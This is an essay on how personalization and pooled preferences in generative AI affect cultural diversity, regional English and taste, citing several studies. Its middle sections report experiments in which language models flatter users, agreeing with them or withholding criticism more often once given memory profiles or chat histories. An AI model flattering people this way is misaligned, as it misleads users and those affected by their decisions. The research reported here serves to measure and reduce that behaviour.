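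The average cosine similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. A simple classifier could tell which country an essay came from 90.6% of the time when it was written without AI and 83.5% of the time when it was written with AI. For essays requesting time off, which don't mention food or festivals, the classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60.0%.

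Indian writers moved toward unaided American essays more than American writers moved toward unaided Indian ones (effect sizes of 0.22 and 0.12). The statistical tests overstate the certainty of this difference because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent, even though each essay appears in many pairs.

Cosine scores can also rise just because texts get longer. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, compared shorter and longer excerpts of the same Reddit comments. Going from 10 words to 150 raised their average similarity eight times as much as the rise that an earlier study had interpreted as a trend toward uniformity. Length probably doesn't explain the Indian and American results, since all four groups wrote essays of similar length.

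Indian participants who wrote about Diwali without AI often described worship and its religious background. With AI, they wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which would fit a holiday almost anywhere.

#### Editing out regional English

In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) gave five small open models existing emails, news and social media posts in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English, and asked the models to make the texts more professional and grammatically correct. For example, "Kindly do the needful" became "Please complete the task".

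The models removed about 53% of the regional expressions, including 71.5% of those that express politeness or social position. (The abstract gives 10%, an average that seems to include texts that had no such expressions.) Some writers want this when they ask for something more professional. But adding a request to preserve "cultural voice" reduced the loss by 29%, and the text kept its meaning just as well. An assistant could store that instruction as a user's preference, which would be a simple form of personalization.

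None of these studies shows that pooled preferences are the main cause. Models may favor American defaults because of their pretraining data, the raters, or the language model that rewrites prompts. Personal reward models would address only the raters' influence.

### Cowen on trade between cultures

In *Creative Destruction* (2002), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that people who worry about global culture often confuse diversity within societies with diversity between them. When societies trade art, music and food, each has more to choose from, but they also become more like each other.

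The variance table from the start can show this, with societies in place of people:

| | Society A | Society B | Within each society | Between societies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before trade | 2, 2 | 8, 8 | 0 | 9 |
| After trade | 2, 8 | 2, 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Narrow shared default | 4, 6 | 4, 6 | 1 | 0 |

Trade here turns all the variety between the two societies into variety within each, without reducing the total. Someone born in society A can now enjoy what used to exist only in B. Cowen thinks this gives individuals more freedom, and that people who object to it sometimes want other societies to stay different for the sake of visitors.

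Cowen's argument would be a defense of AI models if they worked like trade, but a narrow default removes the differences between societies and gives people very little in return. The experiment with Indian and American writers looks more like a narrow default than like trade, because essays became more alike both between the countries and within each one. The experiment measured what people wrote, though, while Cowen is mainly concerned with what they can choose to enjoy.

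Like trade, a model can also give people access to art from other cultures. Someone in Helsinki can ask for pictures in the style of Mexican muralists and get them in seconds, which is far easier than finding an exhibition. That person gains more if the pictures reflect the muralist tradition than if they only repeat stereotypes such as sombreros.

### Raw material for later art

The longest-term worry is that art will become less inventive. New art often combines existing traditions, so if some of them die out, later artists will have less to combine. If generative models speed up that loss, future art could be poorer even if people today are happy with what they get.

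Cowen partly answers this with the example of steel bands in Trinidad, which made their instruments from oil drums that multinational companies had brought to the island. Contact with a global industry gave these musicians new material. But he also accepts that contact can produce a burst of creativity in a small culture and later erode the outlook that made its art distinctive.

Another answer is that traditions now survive in archives, and models trained on those archives might make them easier to find. But archives preserve the works, not necessarily the skills to make them or an audience that knows how to judge them. Archives could also become less useful for training if generated works crowd out the rest. *From remembering to shaping* (2026) describes researchers' concern that models will learn from other models' output and represent fewer and fewer cultures. Developers can act on this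 concern, as Krea has with its filter for AI-made pictures.

The argument that a narrower culture would be less inventive is plausible, but it is the most speculative one in this debate. No experiment can yet show how much invention would be lost.

### Personalized assistants and flattery

Personalization can cause harm even without narrowing. An assistant that knows someone well may tell them what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Dhingra describes this as a failure of personalization, because the model agrees with the person instead of adapting its help to them.

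Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American college students asked a chatbot whatever they normally would, averaging 90 requests each. The researchers then gave five models the students' chat histories, or short memory profiles summarizing those histories, and asked for advice about ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as flattery if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

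| Model | Flattery without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No clear change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

The profiles had a much larger effect than the full conversations for three of the models. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize, which came with the profile, may matter more than the information about the user. Llama became 15 points more flattering after long conversations that had nothing to do with the user, so some of its increase didn't come from personalization.

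Personalization doesn't have to make models more flattering, since GPT 5.1 showed no clear increase. But even without profiles, the models were flattering 30% to 73% of the time, so a system that treats everyone alike doesn't avoid the problem.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems with five models. The memory systems increased sycophancy more than ordinary chat history did, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts facts about the user. A summary such as "believes they are a good manager" may drop the details that cast doubt on that belief.

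#### When agreement is appropriate

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as flattery only when it is inappropriate, such as accepting someone's false claim or inflated view of themselves. Respecting a genuine preference doesn't count.

They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw such agreement, each tailored to an invented person, and tested 14 models on them. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that person just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message.

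The effect was smaller when about 32,000 tokens of conversation on unrelated science and coding questions came between the profile and the message. Inappropriate agreement was then 2.42 points higher than with no added context.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also looked for the same tendency in pooled preference data. Across three datasets, people preferred the more agreeable answer 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. Much of this difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate. So pooled ratings can reward flattery too, but only weakly and not in every dataset.

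#### What people look up

Conversational search may also narrow the information people find. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) found that people asked more one-sided questions when they used a chatbot than when they used ordinary web search. A chatbot that shared their opinion made this worse. The first effect doesn't require a profile of the user, because people can lead a chatbot toward their own view by how they phrase a question.

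#### How far this applies to taste

These experiments are mostly about opinions, facts and personal conflicts, where agreeing with someone can leave them with a false belief. If a person prefers muted etchings and the model makes them, nobody has been misled, and the model has done the right thing by Bhattacharjee and colleagues' definition.

The findings apply much better to feedback on creative work. Suppose someone asks whether their short story is good, and the assistant knows they hope to become a novelist. Praise would please them but wouldn't help them improve, and by Hume's account they need the comparisons an honest critic would make. Some of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' messages concerned the user's own work, though the 6.97-point average also covers factual and moral claims.

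The search findings probably apply less to taste. People look for evidence that supports their political views partly because they want to be right, and few people have that kind of stake in disliking opera. But someone who asks a chatbot for more books like their favorite has also phrased the request in a way that rules out most books.

### Limits on personalization

In *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models* (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and co-authors listed the benefits and risks of personalization for individuals and society, then proposed three levels of control. Governments would set rules that apply to every model and that no user could change. Companies and other organizations could add their own restrictions or requirements. Users could then adjust the model however they liked within those limits.

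Rules about individual pictures work well against content that is harmful in itself. They do much less about gradual narrowing, since every picture in a repetitive series can be acceptable. A rule against narrowing would have to cover the whole series, for example by requiring the system to occasionally offer something outside a person's usual range.

Gârbacea's "bounded personalization" resembles the upper levels of the 2024 proposal, but other recent proposals focus more on how a system uses its information about a user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers withhold a user's profile, or summarize it differently, when a question calls for correction or disagreement. Jain and colleagues think models may be able to detect when they are mirroring a user, which would let developers intervene in tasks where mirroring is harmful.

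For creative work, a developer could apply the same idea by using a person's profile to choose a style but ignoring the profile when that person asks for criticism. Someone might want a poem in their favorite style and then an honest opinion of a poem they wrote.

### Who bears each harm

The harms of filter bubbles and cultural flattening differ in who suffers them, whether those people can tell, and whether anyone can undo them. The comparisons below are judgments, since few of the studies followed people for long.

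| Harm | Who bears it | Can the user notice? | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's range narrows | The user | Not easily, as they don't see what is missing | Usually, if other work is easy to find |
| Flattery | The user, and people affected by their decisions | Rarely, because praise can feel deserved | The profile is easy to remove, but a bad decision may not be |
| Fewer works in common | Everyone, to a small degree | Sometimes, when nobody knows what they are talking about | Yes, if people share works again |
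| Traditions missing or stereotyped | Mostly members of smaller cultures | Members often can, but other users may not | Slowly, with better data and testing |
| Less material for later art | Future artists and audiences | No | Not always, because skills can die out |

A person whose own range narrows at least gets pictures they like in exchange, and can go elsewhere if they get bored. The effects in the podcast experiment faded quickly, which is some reason to think that habits recover.

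Cultural flattening is different because the people who benefit from the default usually aren't the ones it harms. An American user who gets a bacon-and-egg breakfast has no reason to complain, while an Egyptian who keeps getting pyramids does, but their complaints will hardly affect a score averaged over all users. Companies are therefore less likely to discover flattening by watching what most of their customers choose, though this doesn't show that flattening is the larger harm overall.

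### Remedies that don't force a choice

A developer could use a diverse default for open-ended requests instead of a pooled default or a hidden profile. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), participants found that asking for a "standard breakfast" almost always produced a North American one. Some accepted that a model needs a default for vague requests but thought it shouldn't always be Western. They suggested showing results from a range of cultures.

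This would help only if the range was good. Ten breakfasts from ten countries could easily be ten stereotypes, given how prompt rewriting treats Finland and Egypt. A developer would also need variety within each culture and people from each culture to check the results.

Users should also be able to see and change what the system has added. Midjourney already lets people keep several profiles. An image company could also show the rewritten prompt and let the user edit it, so someone who asked for an office in Zurich could remove an added mention of the Alps. For writing assistants, Navneet and colleagues recommend preserving regional phrasing by default and offering a "keep my phrasing" option.

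An off switch for personalization helps only people who know it exists and suspect a problem, and people are unlikely to suspect one when the answers flatter them. It might be more useful to occasionally show users two answers side by side, one with their profile and one without, so they can see what the profile changes.

The remaining option is to show people unfamiliar work on purpose. Suppose someone sees 100 pictures a month, each worth 3 to them, and the system replaces ten with pictures from outside their profile that are worth only 1 on average. The average across all 100 falls from 3 to 2.8. If they discover a style worth 4 and it comes to make up 20 of the other 90 pictures, the average returns to 3. Any further discovery is a gain, even before counting the effect on their taste.

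The system should label these pictures as coming from outside the profile, so people don't take them for mistakes. It should also let people pause them during a project that needs a consistent style.
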